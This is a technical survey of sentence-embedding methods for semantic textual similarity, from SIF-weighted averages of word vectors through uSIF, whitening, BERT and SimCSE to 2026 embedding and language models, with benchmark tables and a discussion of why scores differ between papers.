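Arora and Liang set $a$ to 0.001. The table shows the resulting weights. The frequencies for "the" and "isotropy" come from *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024), and the other three rows are for hypothetical words.

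| Word | Frequency $p(w)$ | Weight $0.001/(0.001+p(w))$ |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.0589 | 0.017 |
| one word in 100 | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| one word in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| one word in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.990 |
| "isotropy" | 0.0000000347 | 0.99997 |

"Isotropy" gets about 60 times the weight of "the". The weight hardly changes among rare words, since it cannot exceed 1. Inverse document frequency (IDF), the traditional weighting in search engines, is a logarithm and keeps rising as words get rarer.

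Weighting can also be applied to word overlap by using orthogonal vectors in step 1 and leaving out the removal. Suppose "is" and "in" each make up one word in 100, "through" makes up one in 1,000, and the remaining words other than "the" have a weight of about 1. The score of the unrelated pair about a dog and a racing driver then falls from 0.36 to 0.05, which is a clear improvement. But the score of the bird pair falls from 0.43 to 0.004, although its two sentences mean the same thing. They share only grammatical words, so once these lose their weight, a high score would have to come from near-matches such as "bathing" and "washing". Weighting reduces the effect of shared grammatical words, but recognizing near-matches requires learned similarities.

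The direction from step 2 appears to be grammatical. For SICK, the words closest to it include "just", "when", "even", "there" and "but". Values of $a$ from about 0.0001 to 0.001 give similar results, and Arora and Liang got almost the same scores with word frequencies from Wikipedia, political blogs or a web crawl.

To speed up training, word2vec randomly skips occurrences of frequent words. Arora and Liang showed that, on average, this amounts to training with a weighted average of the context words, with weights similar to SIF's at $a = 0.0001$.

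### How well the model holds up

Two of the model's steps are open to doubt. The first is the assumption that $Z$ is the same for every topic. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) estimated the ratio of the smallest to the largest $Z$ over a set of directions, which would be 1 if $Z$ were constant. The ratio was 0.7 for word2vec but only 0.065 for GloVe, so $Z$ varies by a factor of about 15 with GloVe vectors.

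The second is the straight-line approximation. Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, object that it is accurate only near $\tilde{c}_s = 0$, but the next step looks for the best vector of length 1. They are correct, but the size of the error depends on the word. For a very rare word the logarithm is already a straight line, so the approximation adds no error. For "the", with $a = 0.001$, the slope is 0.017 at zero, 0.11 where the dot product with the topic is 2, and 0.5 where it is about 4. GloVe vectors have an average length of 8.3, so dot products of that size are possible. A more exact estimate would therefore give a frequent word more weight in sentences whose topic favours it, instead of a fixed weight.

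Karipbayeva and colleagues also argue, because of an algebraic error, that the best values of $a$ require $\alpha$ above 0.99999999, so the topic would have almost no effect on which words the model generates. The definition of $a$ gives $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = aZ$, but their bound divides by $Z$ instead of multiplying. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, $Z$ is at least 100,000 by their own argument, so values of $a$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 put $\alpha$ at about 0.09 or lower, which means the topic produces more than nine words in ten.

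They then found a model that yields the SIF weights without the faulty approximation by placing the weight inside the exponential. This model implies a particular table of word associations, which they used to compute word vectors from a small Wikipedia corpus. These vectors did worse than vectors from the standard association table on word similarity (61.2 against 65.1) and word analogies (27.1 against 29.6). They concluded that the intuition behind SIF, giving less weight to frequent words, does not need the theory.

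Results in the SIF paper also suggest that the derived formula is not special. Over the 2012 to 2015 tasks, GloVe averages with SIF weights and no removal had a mean Pearson correlation of 53.9, while GloVe averages with IDF weights reached 58.8 and did better in all four years. Arora and Liang report that SIF beats IDF by a few points, but their SIF scores include the removal step and their IDF scores do not. The IDF weights had the advantage of being calculated from the test sentences. Aldarmaki and Diab also calculated IDF from a collection of sentences, and found that it scored about the same as full SIF for random vectors (66.8 against 66.6) and slightly higher for word2vec-style vectors (69.7 against 68.3).

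The model is best read as motivation for the method. It explains why weighting and removal might help, but the evidence for using them comes from the test scores.

### uSIF and the length of word vectors

In SIF's model, a word with a longer vector is more probable, whatever its meaning. *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings* (Ethayarajh, 2018) shows the consequence with a constructed example. Suppose two unrelated rare words have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a third rare word has the vector (1, 1). A sentence made of the first two words has the average (1, 1), and so does a sentence that uses the third word twice. Every word in either sentence has a dot product of 2 with that average, so the model gives both sentences the same probability. The repeated word should be more probable because its vector matches the average, which represents the topic, exactly. But the other two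 vectors are longer, which makes up for their poorer match.

Ethayarajh's replacement, uSIF (unsupervised smoothed inverse frequency), makes a word's probability depend on the angle between its vector and the topic. In the example, the first two words are each 45 degrees from the topic and get a factor of 1 − 45/180 = 0.75, so their sentence gets 0.75² = 0.56. The sentence with the repeated word gets 1. The new model leads to three changes in the method:

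- **The weights need no tuning.** The formula becomes $a/(p(w) + a/2)$, and $a$ follows from the vocabulary size, the word frequencies and the average sentence length. For an average of about 11 words, $a$ is 0.0012.
- **Each dimension is rescaled.** Before averaging, uSIF multiplies every dimension by a factor that depends on how large its values are across the words of the sentence.
- **Removal covers five directions instead of one.** uSIF subtracts only part of the projection on each, in proportion to how much of the variation the direction explains.

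The first change is small. With $a = 0.0012$, uSIF's weights are exactly twice SIF's weights for $a = 0.0006$, and doubling every weight doesn't change a cosine. The value 0.0006 lies inside the range that Arora and Liang had already found to work best. The change does help users without rated sentence pairs, who no longer have to choose $a$ themselves. The formula still adds word vectors of different lengths, so the angle matters more in the theory than in the calculation.

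With GloVe vectors, uSIF averaged 69.8 on the 2012 to 2015 tasks, compared with 63.3 for SIF. On the STS Benchmark it scored 71.5, slightly below the 72.0 listed for SIF. Ethayarajh estimated how much each change improved on SIF on its own: 4.4% for the weighting, 5.1% for the removal and 6.7% for the rescaling. All three together gave about 7.6%, so they largely fix the same problem.

### Repairs to the word vectors

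Mu and Viswanath left the theory aside and looked for defects in the word vectors. They found that all the vectors in a set share a large common component. In GloVe, the mean of all word vectors has a length of 3.15, more than a third of the average length of a single vector. After they subtracted the mean, a few directions still dominated, and a word's position along the top two depended strongly on its frequency. They removed the mean from both GloVe and word2vec, along with the top two directions from GloVe and the top three from word2vec.

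This resembles SIF's removal step, but it uses the whole vocabulary, while SIF uses the test sentences. SIF's common direction therefore depends on the dataset. For a set of news headlines, it may include features that headlines share, which don't help tell them apart. The drawback is that SIF must process all the test sentences before it can score any pair.

A different defect concerns individual dimensions. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, treat a word vector as a sample of 300 numbers. The mean of these numbers is close to zero for nearly every word, and in that case the cosine between two vectors equals their Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, and GloVe vectors typically have a couple of extremely large values that can swamp the other dimensions. Replacing each value by its rank limits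 their influence. The similarity of two sentences is then the Spearman correlation between their averaged vectors. (This is separate from the use of Pearson or Spearman to grade a system against human ratings.)

In their work on max-pooling, the same team changed the averaging step. They treat a sentence as a fuzzy set, to which every word belongs to some degree. A sentence with "cat" in it also contains a good deal of "pet" and "animal" and very little of "airplane". The union of two sets should not change when an element is added a second time, and a maximum has this property while a sum does not. Their method DynaMax works in three steps:

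1. Take the vectors of all the words in both sentences as reference points.
2. For each sentence and each reference point, keep the largest dot product with any word of the sentence, or 0 if all are negative.
3. Add up the smaller of the two sentences' values at each reference point, and divide by the sum of the larger ones.

Yokoi and colleagues traced much of the trouble to how researchers average over a vocabulary. An ordinary mean of all word vectors counts "isotropy" as much as "the", although "the" is more than a million times as frequent. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so this mean lies far from the centre of the words that occur in text. They instead weighted each word by its frequency when computing the mean and the variation in each direction. They then subtracted the mean and rescaled the vectors to vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. This shrinks the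 directions that frequent words occupy, so it has the effect of both weighting and removal.

| Correction | Test data | GloVe before | GloVe after | word2vec before | word2vec after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and top directions removed (Mu and Viswanath) | 2012–2015 and SICK | 49.2 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Rank correlation (Zhelezniak and colleagues) | 2012–2016 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
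| DynaMax (Zhelezniak and colleagues) | 2012–2016 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 |
| Frequency-weighted whitening (Yokoi and colleagues) | STS Benchmark | 46.2 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 66.5 |

The first two corrections raise GloVe by about seven points and leave word2vec almost unchanged, so they mostly fix a problem specific to GloVe. Whitening with word frequencies helps both sets and removes the difference between them. Whitening without the frequencies raises GloVe only to 52.2 and lowers word2vec slightly, to 56.0. Much of word2vec's original lead over GloVe therefore seems to come from how the two sets encode word frequency, and little from word2vec representing word meanings better.

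### Where the gains come from

Karipbayeva and colleagues criticised the SIF paper for not testing the removal step separately from the weights. That is a mistake, because its appendix does so. These are the mean scores over the 2012 to 2015 tasks for GloVe and for PSL, a set of word vectors fitted to paraphrases:

| Method | GloVe | PSL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| SIF weights only | 53.9 | 64.2 |
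| Removal only | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Both | 63.3 | 67.8 |

With GloVe, removal accounts for most of the gain. With PSL, weighting and removal each add more than nine points alone and 13 points together. Karipbayeva and colleagues' own comparison is consistent with this. SIF's advantage over a plain average shrank once they removed the principal component from both, but it remained statistically significant with GloVe and with word2vec-style vectors. They accepted the original claim that SIF beats plain averaging with or without removal.

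The share of the gain that comes from SIF weights alone varies across papers. On the 2014 data, the weights added 5.2 points to GloVe averages for Arora and Liang and 8.3 for Zhelezniak and colleagues, though both teams gained between 14 and 15 points from the two steps together. The gains also vary by type of text. With GloVe, the full method raised the score on forum posts about beliefs from 40.5 to 71.8 but lowered it from 47.7 to 35.6 on MSRpar, a 2012 set of news sentences.

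Absolute scores differ even more. For SIF with GloVe vectors on the STS Benchmark, Yokoi and colleagues report 58.7, Aldarmaki and Diab report 67.9, and Ethayarajh reports 72.0, a figure taken from the benchmark's published results. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within one paper.

Aldarmaki and Diab's results separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the word information in the vectors. The table's scores are Pearson correlations on the STS Benchmark. Aldarmaki and Diab generated or trained the first four sets of vectors, using about seven million sentences for training, and downloaded the fifth, which is PSL under another name.

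| Word vectors | Plain average | SIF weights and removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.8 | 66.6 |
| GloVe | 33.6 | 68.5 |
| word2vec (CBOW version) | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Skip-gram with parts of words | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| PARAGRAM-SL999 | 56.4 | 71.6 |

Random vectors contain no information about meaning, yet with SIF they beat the plain average of every set of trained vectors. IDF weights alone raised the random vectors' score to 66.8, so the weights are enough to explain this gain. Training the vectors on ordinary text added another two or three points. On this benchmark, most of SIF's improvement over raw word overlap therefore comes from weighting words by importance, and only a little comes from capturing similarity between words such as "bathing" and "washing".

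Training the vectors on paraphrases brings a larger gain. *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (Wieting, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) started from PSL vectors and trained them further, for use in averages, on pairs from the Paraphrase Database. Plain averages of the new vectors had a mean score of 65.3 over the 2012 to 2015 tasks, compared with 54.7 for the original PSL vectors and 67.8 for PSL with SIF. The further training gave most of the improvement that SIF gives, presumably because it can shorten the vectors of uninformative words and shrink a direction that all sentences share.

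Wieting later trained vectors on ParaNMT, 51 million English sentence pairs made by machine-translating Czech text. A plain average of these vectors scored 79.2 on the STS Benchmark in Ethayarajh's comparison, and uSIF raised the score only to 79.5. DynaMax made them slightly worse on average over the 2012 to 2016 tasks (72.9 against 73.5). The corrections help most when the vectors come from a general-purpose method such as GloVe. GloVe with uSIF scored 71.5, eight points below ParaNMT with uSIF, probably because the ParaNMT vectors better capture which words can replace each other.

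### Word order

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If a sentence $s'$ contains the same words as $s$, each the same number of times, then

$$\mathbf{v}(s') = \sum_{w \in s'} \mathbf{v}(w) = \sum_{w \in s} \mathbf{v}(w) = \mathbf{v}(s)$$

Averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average vector. Their cosine is exactly 1, the highest possible score, so they count as perfect paraphrases. Longer vectors, more training text or vectors fitted to paraphrases cannot change this.

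None of the refinements makes the method sensitive to word order either. The weights in SIF and uSIF depend on the word but not on its position. Common-component removal and rank correlation use only the finished sentence vectors, so they can't distinguish sentences whose vectors are identical. The maximum in DynaMax, like a sum, doesn't depend on order.

The model behind SIF ignores word order, because it treats the probability of a sentence, given its topic, as the product of the probabilities of its words. The average estimates that topic, and two sentences can share a topic while stating opposite things. Averaging therefore suits the lower end of the STS scale, where ratings depend on whether two sentences are about the same subject, better than the upper end, where they depend on whether particular details agree.

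Down-weighting frequent words can make such errors worse. The two sentences about the man, the dog and the canoe differ only in "with" and "in", apart from word order. Because both words are common, SIF weights raise the pair's overlap score from 0.86 to above 0.99, although human judges rated the pair low. Arora and Liang noted a similar problem with "not", which loses much of its weight although it can reverse a sentence's meaning. They gave this as a possible reason SIF did worse than LSTMs at classifying sentiment.

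They also measured how much word order contributes to a neural network's score by training and testing recurrent networks on SICK sentences whose words they had shuffled at random. A simple recurrent network fell from 73.1 to 54.5, and two versions of the LSTM fell from 85.5 to 77.2 and from 83.4 to 79.4. Word order therefore helped, but the LSTMs kept at least 90% of their scores without it. How much a method loses by ignoring word order depends on how many of a benchmark's sentence pairs require it to judge their similarity, and tests with swapped words reveal this loss.

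The proof covers any method that assigns each word one fixed vector. It doesn't cover methods such as Sent2Vec, which also include vectors for short word sequences, because shuffling the words changes the sequences. It also doesn't cover averages of the vectors inside a network such as BERT, where the vector for "dog" depends on the words around it.

Researchers still build encoders from fixed vectors because they are fast, needing only a lookup and an average. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) takes word vectors from a sentence transformer, a neural network trained to represent whole sentences. It then applies a principal-component analysis fitted to sentences and trains the vectors further. In the paper's analysis, this procedure removes components irrelevant to sentence meaning and adjusts each vector's length to the word's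 influence on that meaning, much as SIF's component removal and word weights do. On some datasets the averages rival SimCSE, a basic sentence transformer. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact encoder for Russian, justifies frequency weighting as Arora and Liang did, on the grounds that very frequent words add little specific meaning to an average. Because averaging ignores word order, Wada and colleagues' method gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, although the sentence transformer that supplied the word vectors can distinguish them.

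## Averaged word vectors against trained sentence encoders

Between 2016 and 2019, several teams compared averaged word vectors with trained sentence encoders on the same STS test pairs, and the averages often scored higher. Encoders can use word order and context, which an average of fixed word vectors cannot. This should give them an advantage on STS, but it took years to appear.

### Averages against LSTMs

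In 2016 Wieting and colleagues compared six ways of turning word vectors into a sentence vector, from plain averaging to LSTMs. They trained all six on the same phrase pairs from the Paraphrase Database, then tested them on rated pairs from that database and from other kinds of text, including the yearly STS tasks. The LSTMs did best on the Paraphrase Database pairs, but averaging did much better on the other texts. Its mean Pearson correlation over the 2012 to 2015 STS tasks was 65.3, about ten points above the better of two LSTMs.

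A likely reason is that training an averaging model changes only the word vectors, and a better vector for "washing" is useful in any kind of text. An LSTM also learns how to combine words, and what it learns from short phrases may not carry over to news sentences or forum posts. The result did not hold when Wieting and colleagues trained the models to classify the sentiment of sentences, a task on which the LSTM did very well.

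Arora and Liang then improved the averages further with SIF, reporting gains of about 10 to 30 percent over unweighted averages. On the 2012 to 2015 tasks, SIF raised GloVe's score from 50.4 to 63.3, a gain of 26 percent, which put GloVe above the LSTMs of 2016.

ParaNMT, the large set of machine-translated sentence pairs, allowed a cleaner comparison because Wieting and Gimpel trained both an LSTM and averaging models on it. Ethayarajh lists these models' scores next to those of InferSent, a 2017 encoder that runs a bidirectional LSTM over GloVe vectors and was trained to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The table gives the mean of the yearly Pearson correlations for the 2012 to 2015 tasks.

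| Method | Uses word order | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent (the better of two versions) | Yes | 61.6 |
| GloVe average with SIF | No | 63.3 |
| GloVe average with uSIF | No | 69.8 |
| LSTM trained on ParaNMT | Yes | 71.0 |
| Average of word and three-letter vectors trained on ParaNMT | Only within words | 72.1 |
| Average of ParaNMT word vectors with uSIF | No | 73.0 |

InferSent adds an LSTM to GloVe vectors, but it scored lower than weighted averages of GloVe vectors. With the ParaNMT training data, averaging beat the LSTM by one to two points. Training data mattered much more than the choice between an LSTM and an average.

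The ranking reversed on tasks that allow further training on labelled examples. The ParaNMT LSTM scored 82.8 on sentiment classification, against 80.7 for the uSIF average, and 83.8 against 81.1 on SICK's entailment labels. The LSTM's vectors therefore contained useful information that the averages lacked, but cosine similarity did not capture it on the STS tasks.

A different kind of evidence shows how close InferSent stayed to its word vectors. Lin and Smith (2019), in *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap*, compared 21 ways of representing sentences without using any human ratings. Their method has three steps:

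1. Take a collection of about eight million news sentences and pick 100 opening sentences from it at random as queries.
2. For each query, find the 50 nearest sentences under each of two encoders.
3. Compute the share of neighbours that the two encoders have in common, and average it over the queries.

The overlaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.62. InferSent overlapped most with averaged word vectors, at about 0.2 to 0.3, partly because it starts from GloVe vectors, according to Lin and Smith. Training on entailment still changed most of its neighbours, at least 70 percent of which differed from those of any average.

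### The 2017 benchmark table

Cer and colleagues scored a range of methods on the STS Benchmark when they published it. They ran most of the simpler methods themselves, using the developers' released models. When a method had several versions, they reported the one that did best on the development set. The table shows Pearson correlations for some of these methods.

| Method | How it scores a pair | Development | Test |
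|---|---|---|---|
| ECNU | Ensemble of hand-built features and neural networks | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| BIT | Word information content with a weighted sum of embeddings | 82.9 | 80.9 |
| HCTI | Convolutional neural network | 83.4 | 78.4 |
| InferSent | LSTM trained on entailment pairs | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Sent2Vec | Sum of embeddings trained to work in sums | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| SIF | Weighted average with common directions removed | 80.1 | 72.0 |
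| word2vec | Plain average | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| LexVec | Plain average | 68.9 | 55.8 |
| FastText | Plain average | 65.2 | 53.9 |
| Paragram | Plain average | 63.0 | 50.1 |
| GloVe | Plain average | 52.4 | 40.6 |

The plain averages score far below the trained encoders, but better-designed sums of word vectors score close to them or higher. BIT's system finished 0.1 points behind the winning ensemble and 2.5 ahead of HCTI's neural network. Sent2Vec finished 0.3 points behind InferSent. Sent2Vec can also use two-word sequences, but the organisers ran a released "unigrams" model, which, judging by its name, uses only single words and so ignores word order.

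InferSent's lead over SIF is also less certain than it seems. The organisers copied InferSent's score from its developers, who, according to *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), fitted an additional regression on top of the sentence vectors, whereas SIF's score is a plain cosine. In Gao and colleagues' later comparison, which uses only cosines, InferSent has a Spearman correlation of 68.0 on the same test set.

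The SIF score of 72.0 is for LexVec vectors with 15 directions removed, not for GloVe vectors. The organisers chose these settings after trying several on the development set. Arora and Liang had removed one direction.

Every method scored lower on the test set than on the development set. The five plain averages lost 11 to 14 points, SIF lost 8, and ECNU, BIT, InferSent and Sent2Vec lost 2 to 4. A plain average has almost nothing to tune, so overfitting to the development set can hardly explain its drop, and the test pairs must be harder for it. One known difference between the sets is that their forum posts come from different competition years. SIF and InferSent had the same score on the development set, so InferSent's lead on the test set depends on the choice of pairs.

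### BERT and Sentence-BERT

BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, while GloVe's word vectors are fixed. Reimers and Gurevych found in their 2019 paper on Sentence-BERT that averaged GloVe vectors still beat averaged vectors from untuned BERT on STS. Gao and colleagues averaged BERT's first and last layers, which works better than using the last layer alone, but GloVe scored higher on five of seven datasets, all except STS 2016 and SICK.

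The table gives Spearman correlations. The mean covers the yearly STS data from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark and SICK. All models with BERT in their name use the same base-size network.

| Method | Further training on sentences | STS Benchmark | SICK | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged | None | 53.9 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| GloVe, averaged | None | 58.0 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| InferSent | Entailment pairs | 68.0 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
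| BERT with whitening | None | 68.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Several tasks | 74.9 | 76.7 | 71.2 |
| Sentence-BERT | Entailment pairs | 77.0 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| SimCSE with BERT, unsupervised | Unlabelled sentences | 76.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| SimCSE with BERT, supervised | Entailment pairs | 84.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

BERT was trained to fill in missing words and to recognise whether one sentence follows another. Neither task requires sentences with the same meaning to have similar averaged vectors. Like GloVe's vectors, BERT's share a few dominant directions and have extreme values in some dimensions. Whitening, which makes the vectors vary equally in all directions, raised the mean score by 9.6 points without changing the network. The review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) also describes work in which leaving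 out frequent tokens, punctuation and word fragments before averaging improved BERT's STS scores considerably. These repairs closely resemble SIF's two steps.

Sentence-BERT trains BERT itself to produce informative sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych ran BERT on each sentence separately, averaged the output vectors, and gave both averages and the difference between them to a classifier that chose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. This training raised the mean from 56.7 to 74.9, more than 13 points above GloVe.

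### SimCSE

Gao and colleagues trained BERT more directly, using *contrastive learning*. This method pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. The unsupervised version needs no labelled pairs, because it matches each sentence with itself:

1. Take a batch of 64 sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Run each sentence through BERT twice. During training BERT uses *dropout*, which switches off a random tenth of the values inside the network, so the two runs give slightly different vectors $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_i'$.
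3. Adjust the network so that $\mathbf{h}_i$ is closer to $\mathbf{h}_i'$ than to the vectors of the other 63 sentences.

The quantity that training reduces for sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j')/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the closest wrong sentences count. One pass over a million sentences raised BERT's mean from 56.7 to 76.3, slightly above Sentence-BERT. The team used the STS Benchmark's development set to choose settings but did not train on any human ratings.

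The supervised version uses entailment pairs as matching sentences and adds a contradiction to each pair as a *hard negative*, a sentence that resembles the original but should be embedded far from it. This raised the mean to 81.6.

Gao and colleagues explain part of the gain by showing that contrastive training makes the vectors spread more evenly. For vectors of length 1 and many sentences, the part of the loss that pushes sentences apart has a lower bound. The bound is the left side of this equation, and the right side is the same quantity rewritten:

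$$\frac{1}{\tau m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j = \frac{1}{\tau}\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{h}_i\right\|^2$$

The right side is the squared length of the mean sentence vector, divided by $\tau$. Reducing the SimCSE loss during training therefore tends to shrink the component that all sentence vectors share. SIF's removal step has the same purpose, but it subtracts the shared direction after the sentence vectors are computed.

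Spreading sentence vectors evenly is not enough to ensure high STS scores. Whitening spreads BERT's vectors more evenly, but Gao and colleagues found that it also moves sentences with the same meaning further apart, and its mean STS score is ten points below that of unsupervised SimCSE. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also cite a study in which fine-tuning raised BERT's STS scores while making its vectors spread less evenly. Removing the dominant directions then lowered the scores, because fine-tuning had put essential information into those directions.

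### Why averaged GloVe has several scores

The same baseline, averaged GloVe vectors on the STS Benchmark's test set, has very different scores in different papers:

| Source | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aldarmaki and Diab | 33.6 | Pearson |
| Cer and colleagues | 40.6 | Pearson |
| Gao and colleagues, copied from the Sentence-BERT paper | 58.0 | Spearman |
| MTEB | 61.5 | Spearman |

Comparing the encoder's score from one paper with the baseline's from another could make the encoder's lead look more than 25 points larger or smaller. Several choices contribute to this spread.

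Plain GloVe averages share a large common component, so most of their cosine similarities are high and close together, which can lower Pearson correlation more than Spearman. Gao and colleagues found that, of nine earlier papers, three reported only Pearson, five only Spearman, and one both.

The name "GloVe" covers several sets of word vectors. Cer and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text. Lin and Smith tested those, a 100-dimensional version, and a case-sensitive set that GloVe's developers trained on 840 billion words of web text. Aldarmaki and Diab trained their own GloVe vectors on only about seven million sentences.

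Cer and colleagues prepared the text for each set of vectors to match how its developers had trained it. They removed punctuation for word2vec and LexVec, but for GloVe they used a tokeniser that keeps punctuation marks as separate tokens. A comma then counts as much as a noun in an unweighted average, which may be one reason GloVe came last.

Leaving out stop words is a crude form of weighting, and Sultan and colleagues did this in their word2vec baseline. A paper that drops stop words reports a stronger baseline than one that keeps them, even if both call the baseline an average.

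A widely used evaluation program fits a regression to the training ratings of the STS Benchmark and SICK before scoring, so an unsupervised baseline evaluated this way becomes partly supervised.

Each year's STS data contain several datasets. Some papers pool all of a year's pairs and compute one correlation, while others compute one per dataset and average them. Gao and colleagues scored the same BERT vectors, whitened on the test sentences, both ways. On the 2012 data, the vectors scored 42.9 with the pairs pooled and 63.4 with a weighted average of the datasets. Sentence-BERT scored 71.0 pooled and 66.4 averaged. Gao and colleagues also found that one team had used the weighted average while stating that it followed the Sentence-BERT paper, which pools all the pairs. The choice does not affect the scores in the table above, because the STS Benchmark is scored as a single set, but it affects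 every mean over several years.

Several of these choices changed at once between the 2017 table and the Sentence-BERT paper, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the 17-point gap between 40.6 and 58.0. The ranking within a single table is more reliable if all its methods were evaluated the same way.

### Fixed vectors taken from trained encoders

Averages of fixed vectors returned after 2019 in a new form. Researchers now often take the vectors from a trained network instead of learning them from word counts, a process called *distillation*. There are two main ways to do it:

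- **Average over contexts.** Run many sentences containing a word through the network, collect the word's vector each time and average the results. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe work that used 100,000 contexts and got better vectors than word2vec's.
- **Encode each word alone.** Run every entry in the vocabulary through a sentence encoder as if it were a complete sentence. Model2Vec, a software library from 2024, does this. It then reduces the number of dimensions with a principal-component analysis and gives frequent words less weight.

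Either way, the network runs only once, when someone builds the table of vectors.

Distilled vectors can also be used to test how much context STS requires. They can keep what the encoder learned about individual words, including each word's importance and which words are near-synonyms, but they lose everything that depends on the sentence. "Bank" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans, and averaging discards word order. If a distilled average scores almost as high as its original encoder, the test pairs rarely require the lost information.

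The results so far point in that direction, at least for encoders of moderate strength. Wada and colleagues' distilled vectors rival SimCSE on some datasets. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also examined how well vectors that encode no meaning can perform. They tested many combinations of weighting and post-processing on BERT, two sets of fixed token vectors (one of them random) and other static models, using eight STS, six clustering and twelve classification tasks. After post-processing, the static vectors almost matched the BERT-derived ones on STS, and the random vectors improved the most.

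This agrees with Aldarmaki and Diab's result that random vectors with SIF beat plain averages of trained ones. Without further training, BERT's context-dependent vectors added little to what good word weights achieve alone. But BERT as released is a weak baseline, since GloVe averages had already beaten it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead of today's encoders would remain after distillation.

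### Scores in 2026

GloVe's mean of 61.3 covers seven datasets, but the comparison in *TextME* leaves out one of them, SICK. Over the other six, GloVe's mean is 62.6. To allow a fair comparison with current models, the next table gives mean Spearman correlations over those six datasets. The older models' means are calculated from their individual scores.

| Model | Year | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|
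| BERT, averaged | 2018 | 55.8 |
| GloVe, averaged | 2014 | 62.6 |
| CLIP | 2021 | 68.3 |
| Sentence-BERT | 2019 | 75.2 |
| SimCSE with BERT, unsupervised | 2021 | 76.9 |
| SimCSE with BERT, supervised | 2021 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 2025 | 84.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 2024 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 2025 | 90.4 |

The best model is almost 28 points ahead of averaged GloVe. The two halves of the table come from different papers, which may have pooled the datasets differently, but that wouldn't explain a gap this large. CLIP's text encoder beats GloVe by almost six points, even though CLIP was trained to match images with captions and never to compare sentences.

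In the newest comparison, El Assadi and colleagues also included language models that generate text, testing ten of them against 26 embedding models on ten STS tasks. Two of the tasks are multilingual and one consists of biomedical sentences. The language models read both texts and rated them on the task's own scale, without seeing any rated examples. Most tasks used a fixed sample of 500 pairs.

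| Model | Type | Mean Spearman over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Embedding | 88.8 |
| Octen-8B | Embedding | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Language model | 87.6 |
| Jina-v5-Nano | Embedding | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Language model | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Language model | 84.9 |
| Multilingual E5-small | Embedding | 78.5 |

The best embedding model and the best language model are tied. When El Assadi and colleagues resampled the tasks with replacement 10,000 times, the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to +1.8 points. A language model can compare the two texts word by word, while an embedding model has to compress each text into a vector separately, but the direct comparison brought no measurable gain on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the one language model in the study that does not reason before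 answering, scored higher than all seven open-weight models that do.

The main exception is STS22v2, a multilingual task on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.6 and the best embedding model 69.5. Its text pairs are roughly 900 tokens long, compared with 24 on the STS Benchmark. The gap could arise because a single vector leaves out more of a longer text.

Larger models did not always score higher. Jina-v5-Nano, with 212 million parameters, scored within two points of the best model and above embedding models with 12 and 14 billion. Costs varied far more than scores. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the study's full set of 37 tasks cost $154, about 2,000 times as much as running Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

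Two embedding models with about seven billion parameters each, E5-Mistral-7B and GritLM-7B, scored 49.8 and 55.1. Both scores are below the 61.9 that averaged GloVe reached in MTEB, although that figure comes from the full test sets. The other 24 embedding models all scored between 77 and 89, so the low scores most likely come from a problem with how these two were set up rather than a real weakness in the models.

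*TextME* and El Assadi and colleagues both tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over the six datasets they share, it averages 90.4 in the first study and 92.4 in the second, which used samples. Differences of about two points between 2026 models from different papers therefore mean little.

### What training added

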